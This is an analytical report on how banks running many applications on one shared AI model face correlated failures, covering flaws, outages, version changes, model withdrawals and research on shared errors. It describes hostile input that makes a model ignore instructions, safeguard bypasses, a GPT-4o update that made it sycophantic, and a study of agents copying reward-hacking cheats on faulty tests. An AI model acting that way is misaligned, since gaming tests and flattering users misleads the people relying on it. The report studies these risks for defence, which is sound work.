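One objection to validating everything is the time and resources it takes. In *Lower-risk models face excessive reviews, banks say*, another article on the 44-bank study, banks complain that they spend scarce resources validating models of limited importance. PwC concludes that a single AI model can have too many uses for validators to consider them all thoroughly in time. ASIFMA also argues that risk depends on how a bank uses AI, how far it relies on it and what happens if it fails, so a complex internal tool may be low-risk while a simple model that affects clients is high-risk. It warns that requiring a full inventory record for every use would be an immense burden and would discourage adoption. It also fears an "unmanageable inventory" if banks had to list separately every agent that runs on the same system.

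ASIFMA was responding to draft guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore. The final version, which the authority issued in October 2026, covers all AI technologies but lets firms apply it in proportion to their risks, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). It takes effect in October 2027.

Sharma, by contrast, argues that validation exposes problems such as invented facts so that the bank can manage them. He doesn't expect validation to be exhaustive and would add a library of approved prompts and mandatory human review, which he considers the most important control against invented facts and similar risks. His approach therefore relies heavily on the human checking that Breeden distrusts. Sharma says testing supports his recommendation to validate, but the results are confidential, so other banks can't judge how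 much validation contributed.

Neither position, applied strictly, works in the example of the 300 applications. A bank that looks only at individual uses, as ASIFMA recommends, will miss the $6 billion. Validating all 300 applications separately wouldn't reveal it either, because nobody would examine the model they share.

It would take much less work to give every application a short inventory entry that records its model and version, its yearly volume, and any applications that use its output. ASIFMA might accept this, since it proposes a minimal set of fields for lower-risk uses. It also wants rules on notifying banks of changes to focus on general-purpose AI providers that contract directly with the bank, as the developer of a shared model often does. To keep the inventory manageable, a bank could use one entry for all agents with the same instructions, tools and users.

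The bank could then focus full validation mainly on the applications with higher ratings. It should still validate a random sample of the low-rated ones, because otherwise it can't tell whether the low ratings are right. Validating thirty of these a year, at three person-days each, would take 90 person-days.

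## How does sharing one model turn separate failures into one event?

If 200 applications each fail about once in eight years, a bank can expect an average of roughly two failures a month, whether the applications run on 200 models or on one. But if they share one model, the bank may have slightly fewer failures than that average for years, and then more than a hundred in a single month.

### The arithmetic of failing together

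Take N applications, each with the same probability p of failing in a given month. Failing here means that the application stops working or makes more errors than its owner accepts. On average, Np of them fail. The variance of the monthly count, which measures how widely it swings around that average, is

variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here r is the correlation between the failures of any two applications. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. Each application adds p(1 − p) to the variance by itself, and its correlation with each other application adds a further r × p(1 − p). With 200 applications, there are 200 individual terms and 39,800 (200 × 199) correlation terms, so even a weak correlation of r = 0.01 roughly triples the variance compared with no correlation.

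Suppose each of the 200 applications has a 1% chance of failing in a month. If they fail independently, the number of failures per month has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.98, so the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is 1.4. Ten or more failures in one month would happen about once in 2,000 years.

Now suppose the applications share a model that has a 0.5% chance each month of developing a serious defect, and that the defect gives each application a 60% chance of failing. Each application then has a 0.3% chance each month of failing because of the defect. Its total monthly chance of failing stays at 1% if its chance of failing in a month without the defect is about 0.7%.

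The correlation depends on the chance that two given applications fail in the same month. The defect causes this with probability 0.5% × 60% × 60%, or 0.18%, and coincidence in other months adds about 0.005%. If the two applications failed independently, the probability would be 1% × 1%, or 0.01%. Dividing the excess, about 0.175%, by p(1 − p) gives a correlation of about 0.18. This makes the variance about 72 and the standard deviation about 8.5.

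| | Independent failures | One shared defect |
|---|---|---|
| Each application's chance of failing in a month | 1% | 1% |
| Mean failures a month | 2 | 2 |
| Mean failures in a month without the defect | 2 | 1.4 |
| Standard deviation | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| If one application fails, chance that another given one fails too | 1% | 18% |
| Months with 100 or more failures | Practically none | About 1 in 200 |

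Even the larger standard deviation understates the shared model's risk. A manager who prepares for three standard deviations above the mean would plan for about 27 failures, but about 120 applications fail in a month with the defect and hardly any fail in other months. Each failure probably also does more harm when many happen at once, because employees who can do the work of two failed applications by hand can't do the work of 120.

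The example also suggests where a bank should direct its effort. When a shared defect causes most of the coincidences, the correlation is approximately

r ≈ (chance of the defect) × (share of applications it hits)² ÷ p

Halving the chance of the defect roughly halves the correlation, but halving the share of applications it causes to fail cuts the correlation to about a quarter. The developer largely determines how often defects occur, while the bank has some control over how many applications fail when one does.

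These figures are invented, and real applications differ in how often they fail and how strongly their failures are correlated. Two applications that read company accounts are more likely to fail together than either is to fail with a coding assistant. Even at a bank with 22 applications, the earlier rough estimate for a large UK bank, the same defect would make about 13 fail at once.

### Why testing each application misses it

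A validator who studies one application finds the same evidence with or without the shared defect. The application fails in 1% of months, and its result in one month doesn't affect the next, so it has a 55% chance of never failing over five years. A longer record of that application wouldn't help the validator tell the two cases apart, because they differ only in whether other applications fail in the same month.

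Someone who pooled all 200 records would eventually see the pattern, but the defect has about a 55% chance of not appearing in ten years. If it didn't, the bank would have only about 1.4 failures a month over that decade, and a manager might reasonably conclude that moving to a shared model had made the applications safer.

A bank therefore has to judge the risk largely from how its applications depend on the model and from what has gone wrong for the model's other users. Applications can fail together because of a flaw in the model's knowledge or reasoning, a vulnerability to hostile input, a version change, an outage, or the model's withdrawal. Banks do not appear to have publicly reported a loss from any of the incidents described below. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no losses occurred, since many banks may be unable to record one. *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,'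 failure reporting* (Crosman, 2026) describes a study by the information company Wolters Kluwer that found most banks unprepared to stop or report a malfunctioning AI model.

### A flaw in knowledge or reasoning

A flaw in the model's weights affects every application from the first day the application runs. The flaw may be in reasoning, as in the earlier example of misreading figures in parentheses, or in knowledge. For example, if a regulator changed the size of cash payment that banks must report after the developer trained the model, the anti-money-laundering application, the customer service chatbot and the assistant that answers employees' compliance questions might all give the old figure.

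Banks can take a long time to notice such flaws. Monitoring usually compares an application's results with its earlier ones, and a flaw present from the start affects both. The bank may find out only from later events, such as when a borrower whose loss the model reported as a profit defaults after two years. Nobody may ever check an inaccurate call summary.

Different teams are also likely to discover the flaw at different times. If the credit team finds it in March and the anti-money-laundering team in November, the two errors will look unrelated in the bank's incident log. A monthly count like the one above would then understate the correlation, unless investigators record the underlying cause of each error in a common form. Similarly, published incidents are a poor guide to how common these flaws are, because no single event prompts the developer to write a report.

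The bank can still reduce the share of applications that a flaw affects. An application that looks up the reporting threshold in the current rulebook will usually give the right figure, whatever the model learned in training. If an application's software converts parentheses to minus signs before the model reads the accounts, the model can't misread the parentheses. But this second fix only works for a flaw that someone already knows about.

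### A weakness to hostile input

An attacker who finds wording that makes the model ignore its instructions can try it on every application that accepts text from outside the bank. The credit memo application reads documents that companies supply, and the call summaries draw on whatever customers say. The calculation above may understate the danger from deliberate attacks because it treats a shared defect as a matter of chance, while an attacker can pick the day and start with the most valuable applications.

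The number of applications an attack affects depends on how general the technique is. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes narrow methods of bypassing a model's safeguards, which work in specific circumstances, from universal ones, which work very broadly. Anthropic develops the Claude models, and Fable 5 was its most powerful model for general use at the time. The company reported that internal and external testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal bypass. It expected that someone eventually would, and suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant.

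Anthropic was defending its product in that statement, so the admission deserves more weight than the reassurance. The admission concerns users who try to get forbidden help from a model, particularly with hacking. Hidden instructions in a loan applicant's documents are a different kind of attack, but a bank has little reason to assume that a model resists them better.

A careful attacker will try to keep a successful method secret, so the bank may not notice it for months. Sharing a model can also help here, because a developer that monitors requests from all its customers may spot a pattern that no single bank could find in its own logs, and one correction can then protect every application. But this monitoring can require the developer to keep customers' data. Anthropic, for example, required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could study attacks. A bank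 might find that hard to accept for applications that handle confidential records.

The bank's own best protection is to limit what each application can do. If an attacker deceives an application that only drafts text for an employee, the employee may catch the result, but an application that can send payments may do damage immediately. Banks are also trying to make the models themselves harder to bypass. *Banks to AI labs* (Mousavizadeh and Ayles, 2026) mentions that Santander's AI Lab has published experimental software for this purpose.

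### A version change

When a developer replaces a model version, every application that uses it can change on the same day. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software similarly crashed millions of Windows computers worldwide, even though they had different owners and did different jobs. Users could see those crashes immediately, but a decline in a foundation model can be harder to notice because the model may still produce fluent answers.

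OpenAI made a change of this less visible kind on 25 April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began restoring an earlier version three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI conceded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that a single default personality could not suit them all.

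A more agreeable model could push several of a bank's applications toward the same mistake. A banker who already believed a loan was sound might get a more favorable credit memo, and the model might agree with an analyst who suspected that a money-laundering alert was a false alarm. Both errors would leave the bank taking more risk, so they would not offset each other.

The 2025 episode does not directly show that this has happened. Willison (2025) points out in *2nd May 2025* that ChatGPT used a custom GPT-4o model, which had received five major updates since its launch. Bank employees who used ChatGPT may have noticed the difference, but applications that banks had built on other versions of GPT-4o did not necessarily change.

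A model's answers can also get worse when the developer hasn't released a new version. In August and early September 2025, three separate faults in the systems that run Claude intermittently lowered the quality of its answers. The systems sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code into some outputs, and selected lower-quality responses more often than they should have (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). Anthropic's technical account, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025), dates the first fault to 5 August. Its public incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company had found the causes and put remedies in place by 12 September, 38 days later.

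Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems internally. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) explains that they looked like normal variation in performance at first. The owner of a single bank application would have been even less likely to notice them. As in the earlier example of 300 applications, a small rise in errors would stand out only to someone who collected the error counts from all of them.

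Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware, and customers can reach it directly or through Amazon's and Google's clouds. A fault in one kind of hardware or access route may not affect the others, so two applications that use the same version are not always exposed to the same problem. But these differences also mean a validation result for a version may not hold equally well everywhere the bank runs it.

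In a more recent case, Anthropic restored Fable 5 in July 2026 after a suspension and added a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* (Crosman, 2026) describes these as requests that trigger security controls, and RANE (2026) adds that they included some routine coding and debugging. A bank that had validated a coding application on Fable 5 could therefore have received some answers from a model it had not tested for that purpose.

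Where the developer allows it, a bank can limit the effect of a new version by moving applications to it in stages. If 20 of the 200 applications move first, a bad version can bring down at most those 20 before the bank has a chance to keep the rest from moving. Staging doesn't protect against faults like those of August 2025, because the version doesn't change. To catch those, the bank would have to ask the model the same test questions regularly and compare the answers.

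### An outage

An outage can stop every application that uses the model, but employees usually notice it within minutes, and it is less likely than a hidden fault to cause wrong decisions. Most of the damage comes from delay, so it depends on how long the work can wait. A bank can summarize the morning's calls in the afternoon, but it may have to screen a payment before sending it.

Many outages begin in parts of the developer's system other than the model. OpenAI's *Elevated Errors on API and ChatGPT* describes one on 21 November, during maintenance on a database that supported a service for checking the identity of users and of OpenAI's own internal systems. Two copies of the database failed at the same time, and OpenAI could not revive either. The disruption lasted about three and a half hours, and at the worst point 75% of ChatGPT requests failed. In an ordinary fault, one copy might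 have taken over from the other, but the same maintenance disabled both, much as one defect disables many applications in the example.

A second model from the same developer may not give a bank much protection. Kanchwala reported in *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* that an outage at Anthropic on 24 August 2026 caused errors across several Claude models. It affected the chatbot, the coding tools and the programming interface, through which a bank's own software would normally connect.

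Ten days later, on 3 September, the services of three developers failed on the same morning. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' explanations:

| Service | Cause the developer gave | Duration or end (Pacific Time) |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT and Codex (OpenAI) | A routing error | About 7:43 to 8:17 a.m., with a second period of errors later |
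| Claude (Anthropic) | An infrastructure issue | Over by 9:16 a.m. |
| Grok (SpaceXAI) | An outage at its computing center in Memphis | Up to about three and a half hours |

SpaceXAI apologized to other companies that use the Memphis center, which raised the possibility that the three outages had a common cause, but public information has not confirmed one. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also leaves open whether the developers shared an unseen dependency or the timing was a coincidence.

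A coincidence is more plausible if each service fails often. Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, noted that outages are common but that all three services rarely go down at once. If each developer had trouble on one morning in ten, independently of the others, all three would have trouble on the same morning about once in three years. If each had trouble on one morning in fifty, this would happen about once in 340 years, and a common cause would be a much better explanation. Either way, a bank that used one of these developers as a backup for another could have lost both for part of that morning. Xinhua reported disruption for users but no losses at banks.

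The simplest way to limit the disruption from an outage is to decide beforehand which applications can wait, and to store their requests until the service returns. Employees can do the work of the remaining applications by hand, or the bank can run them on another developer's model. The bank also needs to keep enough employees who still know how to do that work.

### Withdrawal of the model

A bank can lose access to a model that is working properly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received the US export-control directive that Lagarde cited, which barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic offered only to selected users. Because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, the company disabled both models for every customer. Any American bank that used Fable 5 therefore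 lost access along with the European banks.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, although the letter gave no details. The company had seen evidence of only a narrow method, and argued that other public models could do the same things. If its understanding is right, a weakness that might have affected few customers directly stopped the model for all of them.

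Access returned in stages. In late June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and agencies, and Fable 5 came back worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An application that ran only on Fable 5 would have been down for nearly three weeks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration among technology and cybersecurity firms. Anthropic has since agreed to let federal authorities review its most advanced models before release, which might make another sudden suspension less likely.

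In April 2026, Goldman Sachs withdrew Claude from its employees in Hong Kong, who had used it through the bank's internal AI platform. According to The Standard's *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from using Anthropic AI source says*, the bank had consulted Anthropic and, on a strict reading of its contract, concluded that employees there should not use any Anthropic products. *JPMorganChase blocks Hong Kong staff from using Claude* (Crosman, 2026) reported that JPMorganChase took a similar step in June. These are the clearest documented cases of banks losing access to a shared model, though neither bank appears to have reported a loss as a result. Access depended on location, so the same application could stop working in Hong Kong and continue in New York.

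The widest withdrawal had a political cause. On 27 February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of its technology. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products* (2026) explains that the order allowed six months to phase out existing uses. The Defense Secretary also announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the company's dealings with military contractors.

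The dispute was about defense, but it ended unrelated work across the government. The Treasury's most common use was Claude Code, a tool for software developers, according to FedScoop, and many of the other known applications simply saved employees time. The order also reached housing finance, where Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders, ended all use of Anthropic's products at their regulator's direction. The announcement did not indicate any immediate change to how the two companies assess mortgages (Inman, 2026), so there is no sign that lenders lost anything.

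Courts have not settled the matter. A judge in California ruled in August that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case about a different rule. The majority said the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing certain national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A bank with defense contracts could have had to follow each of these changes even though its applications worked exactly as before.

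Commercial pressure generally acts more slowly. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that rising charges for using models have begun to strain banks' relations with developers, and a bank might eventually decide that a model costs too much to keep. In the same month as the export-control order, JPMorganChase's chief data and analytics officer, Teresa Heitsenrether, told a conference that the bank was too large for "any over-reliance on a single provider". Mike Pizzi of Morgan Stanley agreed that systems should be flexible, but said that accepting some dependence on one developer can get a product to market faster. Banks' dependence seems to be growing. Among 50 banks that Mousavizadeh and Ayles follow, publicly known uses of OpenAI's or Anthropic's technology rose by more than 70% in a year.

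The harm depends greatly on how much notice the bank gets. A bank might be able to move 200 applications to another model and test them in six months, but not in a Friday evening. After the February order, the State Department switched its internal chatbot to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 "for now", according to Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute*. A bank that did the same with 200 applications would make 200 version changes at once, with little time to validate any of them.

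Which applications fail together also depends on the cause. The June directive stopped two models but left Anthropic's others running, so it didn't affect applications on an older Claude model. In the August outage, several of the company's models had errors at the same time. The Hong Kong decision covered every Anthropic product in one place, and the February order covered every Anthropic product for one group of customers. A bank that records only the model and version behind each application could trace a flaw or a version change. It would also need to record the model's developer, its hosting and the countries where the application is used to work out in advance what an outage or a withdrawal would stop.

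## How often do errors coincide in practice?

Different foundation models give the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance, although part of the overlap may arise only because some questions are hard for all of them. A bank that runs 200 applications on one model would learn more from how often that model's errors in one task coincide with its errors in another. Researchers have barely measured this, so the correlation of 0.18 in the earlier example is a guess.

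That example counted applications that fail in the same month. Most research looks at errors on the same case, such as one exam question or one person, because researchers can test thousands of cases in a day but would need years to observe enough months.

### The same customer misjudged everywhere

Suppose a bank's credit, fraud and collections applications each misjudge 5% of customers. If the errors are independent, all three will misjudge about 125 customers in every million, wrongly refusing them a loan, suspecting them of fraud and chasing them for a debt. If the errors tend to fall on the same people, that number could be 1,000, even though each application still misjudges 5%. *Picking on the Same Person* introduced a measure of this overlap in 2022, which divides the observed rate of failing everywhere by the rate expected if errors were independent. The ratio is 1 in the first case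 and 8 in the second.

The researchers first tested the effect of sharing training data. They trained one model on German loan records to predict whether a loan was good and another to predict whether it exceeded a certain amount. They also trained models on US census records to predict employment, income and health insurance. In one version of each test, all the models were trained on records from the same people, and in the other they were trained on records from different people in the same dataset. Using the same people generally raised the ratio, though not in every test. The models' individual error rates hardly differed between the two versions.

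The results for shared foundation models were mixed. In an image experiment, the researchers built two models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. They expected more joint failures when both models came from CLIP, a foundation model for images, than when they trained each from scratch, but they found the opposite. They suggest that the models trained from scratch picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected against this.

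With text, the results mostly fitted the hypothesis. The researchers adapted RoBERTa, an early language model, to four classification tasks. Because the tasks used unrelated texts, they could compare failures only by gender group, not by person. Failures overlapped most when the researchers left RoBERTa's weights unchanged and trained a small classifier on top. The overlap was smaller when they fine-tuned all the weights, but also when they changed fewer than 0.1% of the weights. The proportion of weights that two applications share is therefore a poor guide to how much their failures overlap.

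Most bank applications don't change the shared model's weights and differ only in their instructions, documents and tools. In that respect they resemble the version of RoBERTa with the most overlap, so banks have reason to look for joint failures. But the RoBERTa result isn't a good basis for estimating how often they happen, because RoBERTa could not follow detailed instructions or consult a credit policy.

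Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, compared three companies' commercial systems on each of 11 datasets of text, speech and images. On one set of spoken digits, the systems had error rates of 22%, 26% and 47%. If the errors had been independent, all three systems would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but they failed on 12.9%. On all 11 datasets, the three systems failed together more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

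The study also followed the systems from 2020 to 2022. When one system improved, on average only 10% of the cases it newly got right were ones that both competitors had got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have improved on. Better models may therefore take a long time to fix a bank's joint failures.

The calculations are sound, but these systems came from different suppliers and were much narrower than today's foundation models. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers have since tested far more models, almost all of them language models, and have questioned whether independence is the right comparison.

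### Different models, the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the newer studies, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. For 71 models on 14,042 questions, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if each had picked a wrong answer at random. For 349 mostly smaller, open models on 12,032 questions, which usually had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% at random.

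Two models agreed on wrong answers more often if they had the same developer or the same architecture. In the larger group of models, each factor added about seven percentage points to the rate of agreement. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they came from different developers, possibly because accurate models mostly fail on questions with a very plausible wrong answer. A bank that replaces its shared model with a competing developer's best model may therefore get many of the same errors.

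Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate resumes for job openings and simulated employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 employers each picked a model at random, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3% if the employers had ranked applicants at random. This comparison overstates the harm, because all the employers had the same job description and some applicants were unsuitable. They also found that shared errors distort the results when one model grades another.

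Forecasting seems to give even higher figures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions that had since been settled. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was between 0.74 and 0.82. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

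Those correlations are much weaker evidence of a shared fault than they look. Spiro defines the error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 or 0. Two forecasters of the same event subtract the same outcome, so their errors are correlated even if their forecasts are unrelated. Suppose the outcomes are evenly split and two people make up their forecasts independently, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation between their errors will be 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, higher than for any pair of models in the study. Better evidence of a shared fault is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

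Correlations between pairs of applications can also fail to show how often all of them fail together, which is the event a bank should worry about most. For example, suppose three applications each fail in half of all months, and the first two fail independently. If the third fails exactly when the first two both fail or both work, all three fail together in a quarter of months. If it fails exactly when only one of the first two fails, all three never fail together. Every pair has a correlation of zero in both cases.

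Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found a milder version of this problem in real data. All 67 models tested, from 21 developers, got the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%) wrong. That is about 2.5 times as many as a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. With only 17 problems, the true rate could be about 3% to 8%, and a few mistakes in the answer key would matter. Making models write their own answers to a set of multiple-choice science questions also raised the rate of failing together, to 12.7%. Bank applications mostly require models to write their own answers too, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often they would fail together.

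Switching to a different family of models reduces the correlation, but it may do little for the number of joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims. (Two of the three authors work at the bank Capital One.) If both models have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation r, then

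chance that both are wrong = p² + r × p(1 − p)

In one set of tests by Gorbett and colleagues, pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models have an error rate of 10%, that change lowers the joint error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering both error rates to 7% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the joint error rate to 2.8%. In the measured results, mixing families lowered joint errors by about one percentage point with one way of reading the models' judgments and slightly raised them with another. A bank that accepts a less accurate second model for variety could easily end up with more joint errors.

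### When some questions are hard for every model

Suppose two models take a test with 20 hard questions and 80 easy ones. They share no training data, and neither model's result on a question affects the other's.

| Questions | Number | Each model's error rate | Both models wrong, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 20 | 80% | 12.8 |
| Easy | 80 | 5% | 0.2 |
| All | 100 | 20% | 13.0 |

Based on the 20% error rates alone, one would expect both models to be wrong on four of the 100 questions (20% × 20% × 100). They are both wrong on 13, which gives a correlation of 0.56, all of it due to the mix of questions.

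Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this objection to the data from Kim and colleagues. Garg also co-wrote the earlier paper. They used a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, rather than giving each model one error rate, and looked for agreement beyond what those estimates predicted. For the 72 models in one dataset, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

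They do not conclude that the models are independent. Their method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own results, so if all the models share a blind spot, it will classify those questions as hard. OpenAI's models seemed uncorrelated when they analyzed them alone, and the correlation appeared only after they added other developers' models for comparison. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. In the larger and more varied dataset, some excess agreement remained after the adjustment and seemed to be related to who had built the models.

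Other studies also find that some overlap remains after adjusting for question difficulty. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimated the expected agreement on each question from the other models in a group of 38. Pairs that answered unrelated open-ended prompts more similarly still shared more wrong answers on all ten tests, although the association was modest. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which covers 62 tasks, the average correlation within one group of models fell only from 0.90 to 0.84 after an adjustment for difficulty. Claude and Gemini were almost uncorrelated with each other even before the adjustment.

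Toups and colleagues had chosen not to adjust for difficulty in their main analysis. They argued that difficulty depends on who is answering, since people could easily label examples that all the commercial systems had got wrong. If every model on the market misreads numbers in parentheses, for example, a bank using the adjusted measure will count accounts that contain them as hard, although any bookkeeper can read them.

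The best baseline depends on what the bank wants to know. To estimate how much it could lose, the bank should count every joint error, because two wrong decisions about an illegible document cost as much as two caused by a flaw in the model. To judge whether a second model would help, it should adjust for how hard the cases are, since the second model couldn't read the document either. The bank can reduce the problem with parentheses by asking its own staff which cases are hard.

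### One model under different instructions

Studies that compare a model with itself come closer to a bank's situation. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measures how far errors overlap when models sort texts into categories. In one of its three tasks, the two highest overlaps were between runs of the same model with different prompts. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that review work for mistakes. Reviews by one model in separate sessions shared 52% to 62% of their findings, compared with 37% to 46% for reviews by different models. When the same model was given a different context and less information, the overlap was still 60%.

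Larger changes in the request seem to have a larger effect on which errors coincide. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models that choose the better of two answers with models that score answers on a scale. This difference in format was the second-largest source of variation in which errors coincided, after case difficulty. A bank's applications differ even more, since drafting a credit memo and summarizing a call are different tasks that use different documents.

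All of these studies gave the model the same cases each time. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examines whether one model's errors on different questions tend to occur together. Ali put the same set of questions to small language models 30 to 100 times. A model's answers vary between runs because it chooses words partly at random. If something linked the questions, the model would get many of them right in some runs and many wrong in others.

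Ali detected no link in any of the 12 tests where the model drew fresh random numbers for each question. Clear links appeared in all three tests where the questions in a run shared either their random numbers or a set of worked examples in the prompt. The method would usually have detected a weak link across many questions, but it could easily have missed a strong link among nine or ten.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports similar evidence for rough numerical estimates. After a model's average error on each question in each run was subtracted, the remaining errors in its repeated answers were almost uncorrelated. Without the adjustment for runs, one model's errors had a correlation of 0.65 because some runs used a different version of the prompt.

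Ali's test would not detect a permanent flaw in the weights, because the flaw is present in every run. For the same reason, such a flaw doesn't cause a single exceptionally bad month. A month like that requires a change in something the applications share, such as the model version or a standard set of instructions. A bank that pastes the same paragraph of guidance into all 200 applications adds another possible source of shared errors, which it could remove without changing the model.

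*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It puts the failure correlation of agents on one base model "near one" and would give a bank no credit for spreading its risk among them. In the earlier example, nearly all 200 applications would then fail whenever one did. That may be a prudent assumption for an outage, but none of the measurements above supports such a high figure for errors of judgment in different tasks.

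### Errors that spread between applications

Applications can also fail together because one copies another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents, most of them running on one OpenAI model. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which every correct solution would fail. Agents were told to report a task they couldn't complete, and not to write code just to pass the tests. An agent cheated if it passed the faulty test, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required.

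When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the file still cheated. The rejected code still showed them a method that passed the test. A warning from an honest teammate worked well if it came early. After the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it.

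Vaid also placed one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbors' work. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

A bank could create similar conditions unintentionally. Suppose the credit memo application looks up approved memos to use as examples, and one of them passed an automated completeness check because it used last year's figure where this year's was missing. Later memos may copy this substitution, and every one that passes becomes another example. These errors accumulate gradually, unlike an outage, so the bank has a chance to stop them. Vaid suggests marking work as accepted only after it has passed hidden tests. A bank could also remove faulty memos from the examples, although he did not test whether removal works.

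The experiments also show agents failing in the same way without any contact. Some agents worked alone with team instructions that included one sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of these agents, 44% cheated, compared with 6% in a group that had no such sentence and an empty file. A careless line in a bank's standard instructions could similarly affect many applications.

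These percentages may not apply directly to a bank, because every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The habit also faded quickly. In one experiment, agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if they continued the same conversation, against 32% for agents who had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most bank applications start afresh with each request, so stored documents are probably a more likely route than a lasting habit.

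The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. Other research that Vaid cites found that an older Claude model copied cheats more than one of OpenAI's did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. With one shared model, a bank's applications are likely to be either mostly resistant or mostly vulnerable.

### The missing measurement

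The study closest to a direct measurement comes from the insurance industry. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) fine-tuned small foundation models for different tasks, including classifying financial news and sorting messages by emotion, and checked whether a foundation model that produced many errors in one task also did so in another. They concluded that risks accumulate substantially when models share a foundation model, a similar algorithm or training data.

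The paper's measure compares average error rates, so a high correlation could just mean that a weak foundation model is weak at everything. This helps a bank choose a model, but it doesn't show whether two applications fail the same customer or get worse in the same month. The paper also lists only eight language models, and with so few data points, even a correlation of 0.7 would be hard to distinguish from zero.

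No published study appears to have tested whether one current model, used for several of a bank's tasks, makes errors on the same customers in each. A bank could test this with its own records. It would choose 10,000 past customers who had gone through credit, fraud and collections, and establish the right answer for each customer in each task. It would then run the three applications on each of three foundation models, with the same instructions and documents, and record every error.

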